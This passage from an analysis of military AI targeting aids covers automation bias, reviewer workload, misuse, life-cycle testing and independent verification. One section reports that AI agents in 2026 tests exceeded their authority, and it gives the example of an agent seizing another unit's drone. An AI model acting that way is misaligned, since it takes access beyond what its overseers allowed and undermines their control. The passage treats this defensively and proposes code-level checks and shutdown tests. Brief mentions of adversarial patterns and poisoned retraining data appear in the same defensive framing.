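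Analysts should also be careful not to blame every such accident on too much trust. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Ding describes a reconstruction in which the ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received information about the Navy aircraft. If that is what happened, the crew needed an alert about the changed number more than they needed training to be sceptical. This resembles the drone hazard in which the box around a launcher jumps to a bus.

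Friendly fire can occur without over-reliance on a machine. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets over the Red Sea in December 2024 and hit one. Investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a representative sample of 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security scenario, which varied in difficulty, in whether the advice came from a person or an AI, and in whether the adviser was described as highly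 competent. Horowitz and Kahn registered their plan before they began, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The task's difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also made a difference.

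This result may mean that a short introduction to AI could make a crew worse at judging its advice, by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. But the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds, so it does not show what happens when a person takes a course. Its participants also came from the general public, and no lives depended on their answers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The study presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training can reduce the bias. However, the academy selects its students, which could explain part of the difference. Training can also increase trust in the computer, as it did for Patriot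 crews, so its content probably matters more than its amount.

A program can measure the effect for its own system. Testers could show operators 200 vehicles on unlabelled video, then 200 similar vehicles with labels, 40 of them wrong. If the operators misidentify 16 of the 40 wrongly labelled vehicles and 4 of the 40 comparable unlabelled ones, the wrong labels have caused about 12 extra mistakes. Testers should also count how often correct labels prevent mistakes, or the aid will look worse than it is.

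### When a person approves every target

A decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person, but that person may not have time to make it. If a tool proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as American forces struck on the first day in Iran, five officers working around the clock without breaks would have 7.2 minutes to review each one. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can complete only 720, and the other 280 targets must wait or receive only a brief look.

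This problem would remain even if the officers had no automation bias, because an officer who rightly distrusts the tool still can't check a building's history in 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* also notes that automation bias is not the only source of risk in military decision support.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how well officers review proposals. Suppose 40 of 1,000 proposals in an exercise are wrong, and the officers approve 980. Even if all 20 rejections are correct, the officers have approved half the wrong proposals. In a real campaign nobody would know that 40 were wrong, and the 98% approval rate could be mistaken for evidence that the tool works well. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This could reveal an officer who approves everything in five seconds, but only an exercise with known errors can show how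 many errors the officers catch.

The best design measure is to limit the number of proposals the tool makes. In the example, the tool could stop at 720 a day unless commanders added reviewers. It could also hide its ranking until the officer has looked at the site and recorded a first impression. This would lengthen each review, so a program might require it only for targets near homes, schools or hospitals. Commanders will object that a limit lets some real targets escape. They can raise the limit by adding staff or making checks more efficient, but simply allowing less time per check would reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch.

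Hawley saw the same problem in air defence. Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. For a targeting tool, a better requirement would specify the minimum time per review, the evidence each officer must see, and the share of known errors that officers must catch in an exercise.

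### Deliberate misuse

Nagy and Miller list accidental and intentional misuse as a single cause of AI failure. An analyst should separate them, because a warning may stop a careless operator but not a determined one. Passwords also do little to prevent misuse by someone who has permission to use the system.

An analyst authorised to use a tool that combines drone video with telephone records could use it to follow a former partner. The developer could limit each analyst to an assigned area and require a mission number for every search, and a supervisor in another unit could check a random sample of searches. Requiring a second person to approve strikes helps only if that person sees the original evidence and can safely refuse a superior. The search limits may delay urgent searches, so the search log should state who can lift them and for how long.

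### Interference and capture

An enemy may jam a system, read its data, corrupt its output or take control of it. The analyst has to work out what would happen at each moment of a mission. If jamming begins before the drone fires, the software can block the launch. If it begins after launch, the operator can no longer steer the missile away from a bus. The team must decide in advance whether a missile that loses its link should continue or turn towards empty ground. If it always turns away, the enemy can easily protect a launcher by jamming the link.

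An enemy that captures one drone could learn how to deceive the others. If the drone is intact, engineers could copy its recognition aid and test thousands of paint patterns on the copy until they find one that makes it classify a launcher as a farm truck. Encrypted storage and automatic deletion make this harder. Crews also need a rule to report a lost drone at once, so that the program can assume the enemy has a copy of the aid and change it on the remaining drones.

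Analysts cannot easily assign a probability to such attacks, because an enemy will repeat whatever works. They can instead record how severe the result would be and what access, equipment and time an attacker would need.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In tests during 2026, AI agents sometimes went beyond what people had authorised. This behaviour needs its own entry in the hazard log, because the user may have done nothing wrong. For example, an operator might tell an agent to keep a launcher in view, and the agent might take control of another unit's drone to get a better angle. If the analyst records this as user misuse, the remedy will be to train or punish an operator who gave a reasonable instruction.

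The developer should give the agent access only to its own drone and have ordinary code outside the model check every command. Telling the agent to stay within its orders is worth doing but is not an adequate safeguard, because it may not comply. Tradewind AI's checklist includes procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers must test that shutting down the agent in flight leaves a person or a simpler program in control of the drone.

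### Safety analysis or military law?

One can reasonably argue that misuse should be left to lawyers and commanders. MIL-STD-882E counts only unintentional harm as a mishap, which excludes an operator's deliberate killing of a civilian. Safety engineers have no special skill in judging intent and cannot sensibly estimate how many officers will commit crimes. If they treated a war crime as a design flaw, the person responsible might also escape blame.

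The Patriot shootdowns show the danger of relying on discipline. For the Tornado, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so there was no violation to punish. For the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. It might have made one officer more careful, but any other battery in automatic mode would still have fired when its launchers became ready.

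The hazard analysis should cover over-reliance and use outside the system's operating envelope, since competent people acting in good faith can do both. For deliberate misuse, courts and commanders should decide who is guilty, and engineers should limit how much harm one person can do before somebody else notices. The hazard log entry for such misuse can leave the probability blank, as long as it gives the severity and the safeguards and goes to both the program manager and the unit's legal adviser.

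## Testing once and checking throughout the life cycle

The evidence behind a hazard log comes from one version of a system, tested in certain places on certain dates. Developers may later retrain the drone's recognition aid, the unit using the drone may move, and technicians may replace the camera. Program staff therefore need to know how much the original test proved and which changes require a new test.

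### What a single test can prove

Suppose the aid makes a dangerous error, such as labelling an ambulance "launcher", in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If the aid makes a single error, testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the 1 in 1,000 limit.

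The calculation assumes that testers report every attempt. An aid that errs on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without an error. If a developer tests ten such versions separately and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

Even a good system can easily fail the test. An aid that errs once in 3,000 trials has a third of the allowed error rate, but only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to err no more than about once in 28,000 trials. A developer who plans for exactly 3,000 trials should therefore expect to need more.

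Almost no program can run three million live trials, which would take more than 16 years at 500 passes a day. Engineers can reduce the number by adding a separate safeguard, such as a heat sensor that checks each proposed target. If the aid and the heat check each fail no more than once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together no more than once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support that figure, at somewhat lower confidence. But if smoke can make both sensors fail, the failures are related and the calculation no longer holds.

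### When the result stops applying

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers make 3,000 passes without an error over 30 days, 100 a day, in the same weather and with the same few vehicles each day. Survey statisticians correct for this grouping by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in a group and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 passes count as about 275 independent ones. The testers can rule out error rates above about 1 in 90, whereas 3,000 independent passes would let them rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

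Moving a system to a new theatre can also make its test results less relevant. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean passes took place in forest, those 60 support an upper limit of about 1 in 20 on the failure rate there. A unit that moves to a forested theatre has a test report listing 3,000 clean passes, but 2,940 of them provide little evidence about how the system will perform there.

Retraining changes the aid, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. But a new version usually behaves much like the old one, so the old trials keep some value. How much depends on what has changed, and testers can find that out only by running both versions on the same pictures.

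The Department of Defense accepts much of this in its guidebook on developmental testing. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes to a system make it even harder to generalise from individual tests.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can show the aid 100,000 ambulances in snow, smoke and fading light, including scenes too rare or dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires programs to plan simulations of rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must also connect live equipment to simulated forces so they can explore failures safely.

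However, a million simulated runs without an error show only that the error rate is low inside the simulator. In the field, the aid will also encounter things that the simulator's designers left out, such as steel plates that farmers have welded to their tractors. Showing that these cause an error less than once in 1,000 trials again takes about 3,000 real trials, unless the team has other evidence that the simulator predicts real results. The team could collect such evidence by staging the same few hundred passes live and in simulation, then checking whether the aid makes the same mistakes in both.

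Simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes because engineers can try to reproduce them in the real world. If the aid mislabels a simulated ambulance half hidden by a wall, engineers can park a real one behind a wall and check whether the error recurs. Finding that error through random live trials might have taken years. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require "digital twins", which are simulated copies that engineers update with data from the real system. Those updates should make the simulator more realistic, though the data still come only from conditions in which the real system has operated.

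### Duties at each stage

If one test can't settle the matter, the checks have to be spread over the system's life. For the recognition aid, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the team analyses | Evidence it keeps | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Which errors could kill, and who could stop them | Hazard log, operating envelope, re-test criteria | Only a warning protects against a deadly error, so the design must change |
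| Data | Gaps, labels and origins | Data record, plus test pictures that developers never see | Nobody has pictures of snow, so the envelope must shrink |
| Training | Errors for each vehicle type and condition | Results for every version, including failed ones | Errors cluster on ambulances, so the team needs more data |
| Integration | The aid, drone, radio link and crew together | Trials of crews with and without the aid | Crews miss most wrong labels, so the screen or the concept must change |
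| Fielding | Differences between real and tested conditions | Monitoring results, incident log | Alerts pass a set limit, so the team re-examines the data |
| Update | What the new version does differently | Regression results, dated approval | The new version mislabels a protected vehicle, so training resumes |
| Retirement | Who might still use the aid or its data | Record of deletion, lessons for other programs | Another unit wants the aid, so a new concept stage begins |

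Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, use only four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy. At each stage, the team checks which laws and policies apply, works out what training and screens people need, and updates the risk assessment. Repeating these tasks matters because otherwise a team may rate a risk as unlikely during planning, when it knows least, and never look at the rating again.

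At the data stage, the Department of Defense adds two datasets to the training and validation sets described earlier. Developers and testers share a test set, which measures the model's abilities and limits. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It must contain no picture from the other three sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs and grow over time. The program manager and the test organisations together appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

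Integration should be tested separately, even if the trained model has passed every test. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's computer, and compression can change some of its answers. The department therefore tells testers to consider these effects. Tradewind AI's checklist includes tests of each component alone, of all the components together, and of the devices in a swarm working with one another. Assaad and Hepworth warn that a platform may work by itself but fail once developers connect it to others.

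Retirement gets the least attention. If a unit stops using the aid but leaves it on a shared network, somebody may install it on another drone years later without the hazard log. Tradewind AI recommends deciding in advance which conditions will automatically end a system's use and what will happen to its hardware, software and data, so that nobody repurposes them harmfully.

### Monitoring for drift

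Once crews are using the aid, its accuracy can drift even if nobody changes its own software, because harvested fields or a dirty lens can change the images it receives. An update to a sensor's software can also change them. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force, calls detecting such shifts a major challenge because they often happen gradually.

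The aid's own confidence scores are a poor way to detect unfamiliar conditions. According to the National Academies, AI models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data. A separate monitor can instead compare the brightness, viewing angle and mix of vehicles in recent video with those in the test data. This takes little work because nobody has to establish what each vehicle really was. The monitor can detect that conditions have changed, but not whether the aid is making more mistakes. To measure mistakes, people have to label a sample of recent video.

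Testers should also test the monitor. The National Academies suggest simulating an attack that makes the model fail, then checking whether the monitor detects it. A program that skips this test may take the absence of alerts as proof that the model is working properly.

### A trigger for the recognition aid

A trigger is a measured limit that, when crossed, requires someone to act. At its farmland error rates (95% detection and 2% false alarms), the aid should raise about 29 alerts per 1,000 vehicles if 10 of them are launchers. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. The program could set the limit at 45 alerts, about three standard deviations above the average. The aid would exceed that limit by chance only about once in 500 checks.

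The requirement might read: "If the aid raises more than 45 alerts in a block of 1,000 vehicles, the system shall withhold its labels until a named officer has reviewed the alerts and restored them." The aid would raise about 57 alerts per 1,000 vehicles at its forest error rates, so the first check would catch the change about 94% of the time.

The officer needs that discretion because the enemy may have brought in more launchers. With 30 launchers per 1,000 vehicles, an aid that was working properly would raise about 48 alerts on farmland. Analysts would compare the alerts with the recorded video. If most of the extra alerts were real launchers, the officer could restore the labels and adjust the limit. If they were mostly tractors, the team would go back to the data stage.

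This trigger would hardly respond to missed launchers. If detection on farmland fell from 95% to 50%, the count would drop only from 29 to 25. The unit therefore needs another check, such as driving a vehicle built to look like a launcher past the camera 20 times a month, at varied places and hours. If the aid missed four or more of these passes, the unit would suspend the labels. An aid that detects 95% would fail this check less than 2% of the time, while one that detects only 70% would fail about 89% of the time.

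Even a good trigger may come too late. With the aid's forest error rates and the earlier assumptions about the crew, a wrongful strike would occur about once in every 2,000 vehicles. The chance of at least one during the first 1,000 vehicles, before the monitor produces any results, is about 39%.

### Regression tests, incident logs and withdrawal

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose a drone's old software mislabels 50 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new version mislabels 40. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but 15 of its 40 errors may involve vehicles the old version labeled correctly. If those 15 are all ambulances, the update has made the drone more dangerous. Testers should therefore compare the totals and also list the new errors.

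Recorded video makes repeated testing practical because a computer can run 3,000 old passes through each new version overnight. The Department of Defense tells testers to automate such work as far as possible. But the recordings contain only past conditions, so a program still needs some live trials. Developers may also tune the aid to recordings they know, so testers should keep adding new material to the independent test set.

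An incident log should include near misses. If the operator and the commander each catch nine in ten wrong proposals, only one error in 100 ends in a strike, so a log that recorded only strikes would leave out 99% of the errors. The log should also record how many vehicles the aid examined, since ten errors in 200 vehicles is a much higher error rate than ten in 20,000. Tradewind AI asks programs to send near misses to a shared incident repository so that others can learn from them.

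Checking a system throughout its life cycle works only if users report incidents. In December 2025, GAO recommended agreements on how testers would keep collecting users' feedback. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the Navy rejected that recommendation, the only one of the 13 that the Pentagon refused outright.

Withdrawal criteria define when crews must stop using the aid. They might include a strike on a protected vehicle, two confirmed drift alarms in a month, or a camera change that goes untested for 30 days. Writing them before fielding helps because commanders who depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it. The Department of Defense also wants systems that can return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the aid, the safer mode is unlabelled video. An earlier version may be no safer if it was never tested with the current camera.

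### What the official texts ask for

The National Academies' study is now mainly of historical interest, but its basic division of labour still makes sense. Developmental testers use data that developers have not seen, operational testers look for conditions that degrade performance, and monitors watch for problems that both missed. The study also warns that an enemy may corrupt the data used for retraining after deployment. An update meant to repair drift could introduce a hidden flaw, so a program has to check the new data as carefully as the original data.

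The Pentagon's later guidance consists of manuals and guidebooks. CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains that the manuals set out what programs must do and the guidebooks show practitioners how to do it.

The developmental guidebook of February 2025 treats testing as a continuum instead of a series of separate events. Testers join a project early, help write testable requirements, and keep checking the system after it is fielded. The guidebook recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system, as a supplement to physical tests. It leaves a fuller account of how testing supports safety engineering to later editions. The Department of Defense (2025) published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September.

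The operational manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to remain in force, since the Pentagon's operational test office still listed it in March 2026 on the page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. It is the most useful of the texts for life-cycle checks because it assigns duties. The program manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers must repeat when the program adds a sensor or data feed, or when the threat changes. Testers must help detect drift promptly.

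The manual sets no numerical limits, which is reasonable for rules that cover everything from engine software to missiles. But a program could therefore choose a trigger so loose that it never goes off. A reviewer should check whether the trigger would have gone off in known cases of failure, such as the move to the forest.

The Responsible AI Toolkit, the source of Tradewind AI's checklist, is the broadest and the least binding. It covers some hazards that performance figures would not show, such as operators losing their skills because they rely on the system. It also includes reassessment on a regular schedule and after changes.

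The manual excludes language models, and the guidebook leaves them to a later edition. A program that uses one to rank targets therefore has the toolkit's general questions but no detailed test procedure from either document. Vendors also update language models more often than other models.

### The call for a continuous evaluation system

The call to industry for faster test tools, mentioned earlier, was an attempt to fill part of that gap. It came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes MYSTIC DEPOT, the program the unit runs with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies had until 24 March 2026 to propose a set of government benchmarks, meaning standard tasks with agreed scores, and a "harness", the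 software that would run any vendor's model through those tasks and report the results.

The harness would work on secret networks and on computers with no outside connection. It would simulate failing communications and launch automated attacks on the model. Peck reports that the unit also wanted safe audits of AI agents and no built-in advantage for any vendor. The benchmarks had to be hard for vendors to game.

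The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced a winner. In August, War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* still described the department as relying on vendors' benchmarks and lacking its own independent infrastructure. Work may be going on out of public view, but there is no public evidence that the models troops use now pass through such a system.

The word "continuous" in the solicitation could also mislead. As DefenseScoop describes it, the monitoring layer would automatically take in and evaluate models. That would help with a new release, but it would not catch an old model that had started to fail because the unit using it had moved. To catch such failures, the harness would need a regular supply of labelled examples from the field.

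CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, points out that technical measures such as benchmark scores may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends revising these measures as developers learn more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends making benchmarking a regular part of defence testing. Both recommendations seem right, provided someone periodically checks whether crews using the higher-scoring model make fewer mistakes.

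### Cost, scarce data and vendor updates

The obvious objection to checking throughout the life cycle is that nobody has the staff. War on the Rocks reports that the number of frontier vendors authorised for the Pentagon's most secret networks rose from one to eight in May 2026. If each released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 evaluations a year, and more if they tested each model's many uses separately. Khlaaf says in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the pace of the Pentagon's earlier frontier-model contracts allowed. Military Times reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant responsible-AI posts during a restructuring.

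This is a good argument for matching the testing effort to the danger. A model that drafts supply reports could go through only an automated regression test. One that ranks targets would also need new live trials and exercises with crews. If the program lacks the staff for those trials, it can keep the old version for targeting while other users move to the new one.

Lack of battlefield data is harder to fix. Enemy launchers are rare, and after a strike nobody may be able to tell what the vehicle was. Even when the military has the data, it may not have the right to use it. War on the Rocks reports that vendor contracts often prevent the Pentagon from training AI on data from its own operations. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that officials at the agency that works on Maven found it difficult to determine what rights they would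 need. A program should settle these rights before signing a contract, because monitoring is of little use if the vendor owns the resulting data.

Vendors can also change a model without the buyer's involvement. Agencies told GAO that they buy AI as a continuing service, so the product they tested may not be the one they use a month later. Contracts can address much of this problem by fixing the version, requiring notice of any change, and letting the buyer refuse an update until it has passed the tests.

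A complete change of vendor is easier to notice but needs more work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. Tests of the old model do not count as tests of its replacement. Programs that kept their own test cases could at least rerun them on the new model, but those that relied on the old vendor's scores would have to start over.

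### When later checks excuse weak early ones

War on the Rocks calls "test now, deploy forever" obsolete because generative models change constantly. That understates the problem, since an aid would fail in the forest even if its software had not changed. But deploying now and testing forever could be worse. If testing has no fixed end, officials may never have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and program managers can answer every doubt by promising to monitor it.

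Monitoring cannot replace the first test for a deadly hazard, because it relies on counting errors, and some of those errors kill civilians. The promised monitoring may also never happen, as NPR's account of three projects with uncertain monitoring suggests. A sensible rule would let monitoring justify a later review, but not a weaker review before fielding unless the program also narrows the aid's use. For instance, a crew could receive the aid early to search for vehicles while the software blocks it from proposing targets.

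### Reviews by date or by event

An event-driven review follows a change, such as a new camera, while a fixed review happens on a schedule. Event-driven reviews should take priority because the people in charge usually know about the most dangerous changes in advance. The unit in the example knew it was going to the forest, and forest trials before the first flight could have revealed the problem without exposing anyone to the 39% risk of an early wrongful strike. A fixed review six months later would have come too late to prevent such a strike.

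But an event triggers a review only if somebody recognises it. A technician who installs new camera software may not know that it could affect the labels, and a lens can cloud gradually, with no single event to trigger a review. Scheduled checks are needed to catch such changes, and their timing should depend on use. A drone that films 200 vehicles a day reaches 1,000 in five days and would film about 219,000 over the three years that an approval would last under the Coons-Reed bill. For the aid, a check after every 1,000 vehicles therefore makes more sense than one on a set date. Maps and records of protected sites still need checks at fixed intervals, because they go out of date even when the drone is not flying.

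## Independent verification after the hazard analysis

Independent verification gives the finished hazard analysis to people who did not build the recognition aid, so that they can find errors in the analysis. Their pay, schedule and chain of command must not depend on the system's approval. The builders know the system better than anyone else and could run all of these checks themselves, but they share the assumptions that went into it and want it to pass.

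NASA, which has long used independent verification for spacecraft software, reports that problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found "well into operations", although the agency's best engineers had worked on it. It credits new tools and fresh perspectives with finding such problems. NASA is not a neutral judge of its own program, but a second team with different assumptions should find some problems that the first team missed.

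### One hazard, from the log to a decision

In one entry in the drone's hazard log, the aid labels an ambulance "launcher" at dusk, and the crew strikes it. The developers rate the severity Catastrophic. They assume that the aid makes this mistake with 1 ambulance in 100 and that the operator and the commander each miss 1 wrong label in 10. That gives one strike per 10,000 ambulances filmed at dusk, which rates as Remote, so the risk is Serious. To reduce it, they have added a monitor that withholds labels when the picture is too dark. The aid mislabelled none of the 20 ambulances in their dusk tests, and they want to close the entry.

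The verifier first checks whether the list of hazards is complete. Her team writes its own list before reading the developers' log, because people who have already read a list tend to think of similar hazards. The log omits one item on her team's list, the risk that an ambulance's flashing lights confuse the aid or the monitor.

She then traces each hazard to a requirement that should prevent it and a test that would reveal a failure. For the ambulance hazard, the requirement listed in the log is that the aid label 95% of vehicles correctly at dusk. If fewer than 5% of the vehicles are ambulances, the aid could meet that requirement while mislabelling every ambulance. She asks for a new requirement that the operator see the label "launcher" on no more than 1 ambulance in 100.

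Next, she repeats the key test with pictures the developers have never seen. Her team films 300 separate passes by ambulances of several makes, on different evenings, half with lights flashing. With the monitor switched off, the aid labels the ambulance "launcher" in nine passes. That is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 1.4% and 5.6%, so the aid alone does not meet the new requirement.

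The data records help explain why. All 20 ambulances in the developers' test were the same make and drove past on the same evening. Seven of the nine ambulances that the aid mislabelled in the new trial had long equipment racks on the roof, and the training data contain no ambulances with racks.

Her team also attacks the system. The monitor measures the average brightness of the picture, so they try to raise it and find that an ambulance's flashing lights are enough. The monitor then classifies the scene as daylight and leaves the labels on, which makes it least reliable for the vehicles it is supposed to protect. An enemy could get the same effect with a searchlight.

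She can now check whether the safety measures work together on the real drone. With the monitor on, the operator still sees seven of the nine wrong labels. In an exercise, the operator and the commander each miss half of the wrong labels, because both look at the same labelled picture. The chance of a strike is therefore about 1 in 170 per ambulance. That rates as Occasional, and the risk is High.

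The developers replace the monitor with a simple rule. The drone calculates the sun's height from its clock and position, and withholds all labels from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise. The rule is ordinary code, so the verifier can read it. She tests it with the wrong time zone and with satellite navigation jammed, then films the 300 passes again, and no labels appear.

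The verifier must also confirm that the drones in the field carry the software version she tested. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew downloading new training data for a weapon over a bad connection. The download breaks off several times, and someone misplaces the checksums, the numbers that would reveal a damaged file. The crew believes it has a good copy but has no way to check. The verifier could have the drone's software start only if its digital fingerprint matches the one in her report.

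She can now recommend closing the entry, although the hazard remains. A crew searching by eye at dusk may still mistake an ambulance for a launcher, so the risk stays at Medium or higher and an official still has to accept it.

Suppose instead that commanders insist on labels at dusk because the enemy moves its launchers then. The verifier then refuses to recommend closure and reports a High risk. Someone with enough authority must either accept that risk in writing or leave the labels off.

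### Accepting the risk in practice

The rating matters to the program office partly because it determines who must accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's usual rules, a service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A manager who can keep the ambulance entry at Serious avoids taking it to the acquisition executive. Independent verification is most useful for ratings close to the boundary between two levels, where a small change in an assumed error rate changes who must accept the risk.

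Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace program executive officers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. If these executives inherit the power to accept Serious risks, the people under most pressure to deliver quickly will also decide which hazards are tolerable. His distinction between acquisition and operational risk also doesn't hold for deadly hazards, because a hazard missed during acquisition becomes an operational risk when troops receive the system.

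The accepting official needs more information than a colour-coded rating provides. For the ambulance, a useful report would fit on one page and give the measured error rate and its range, the conditions nobody tested, any point on which the developers disagree, and the restrictions on which the rating depends. It should reach the official unedited. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a study of Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, recommends that verifiers present their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time. That way, a program manager cannot soften them first.

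### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, the main engineering standard on verification and validation, specifies three kinds of independence. The National Academies define them in much the same way.

- **Technical independence** means that the verifiers took no part in development and form their own view of the problem. They should also have their own test tools. If they borrow the developers' simulator, they need to test the simulator too, because it may hide the errors they are looking for.
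- **Managerial independence** means that the verifiers belong to an organisation outside the program. They decide what to examine, how to examine it and which problems to raise.
- **Financial independence** means that somebody outside the program controls their budget, so that a manager who dislikes their findings cannot cut it.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. During the Shuttle program, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the head of the center, so the program's managers could not give it orders. But the Shuttle program paid for part of this work, so the office was not financially independent. The Navy's Trident submarine program was more independent in all three ways. One Navy laboratory wrote the software and a separate one verified it.

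Verifiers should also appear independent. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide based on the 2012 edition of the standard, calls for independence "both in reality and perceptions". A crew will put little trust in a certificate it suspects was issued as a favour to the manufacturer.

### Who could verify the aid?

No existing body meets all of these conditions and also has the staff and the authority to act on what it finds:

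| Body | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Power over fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own testers | Partial | No | No | Advises the program manager |
| The Navy's weapon safety certifier | Yes, unless it helped with the design | Yes | Depends on who pays for the review | Can withhold certification |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Yes | Yes | Separate from programs, but the Secretary can cut its staff | Reports, but has no general veto |
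| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Partial | Weak for AI | Weak for AI | Could withhold approval under Coons-Reed |
| Britain's Defence Safety Authority | Yes | Yes | Separate from equipment programs | Can order dangerous activity to stop |
| Outside laboratory or contractor | Usually | Depends on who hires it | Depends on the contract | Advises |

The program's own testers know the system well and can raise a problem the day they find it, which makes them essential for finding faults early. However, the program manager sets their schedule.

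The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), the Navy's certifier, is outside the program and already works with MIL-STD-882E. But under Nagy and Miller's proposal for avoiding code checks, its evaluators would also look for ways to add a human check to a learned function. An evaluator who suggests such a check and then certifies the result is partly evaluating her own suggestion. Someone else at NOSSA should test whether the human check catches errors.

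The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whom the Coons-Reed bill names as reviewer, has the clearest conflict of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), an August 2025 memo placed the Pentagon's AI office under this official to "drive AI adoption". The same Under Secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board, which waives rules that slow military AI down, and under the bill would also confirm that the AI is safe to field.

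The U.S. Senate bill does, however, make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for seeing that covered AI systems work in realistic conditions, whether or not they are on the Director's oversight list. The Director would also have to test whether developers can quickly retrain a system to correct unintended behaviour. These duties are sensible, but the Director's office would need the staff to carry them out.

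Britain's regulator is a good model of managerial independence because it is inside the Ministry of Defence but outside the teams that buy and operate equipment. But it is organised around fields such as aviation and explosives, so a program that only ranks targets may not clearly belong to any of its branches.

Outside laboratories and contractors can supply skills the government lacks. The Army's AI infrastructure program, Project Linchpin, has bought test and evaluation as a service, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). If the program office hires the testers and decides whether to renew their contract, the testers have a reason to report what the office wants to hear. A better contract would pay them a fixed fee from another office's budget, whatever they find.

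### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of weapons. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

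GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what happened next. Its table of authorised civilian posts shows a sharp fall and a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
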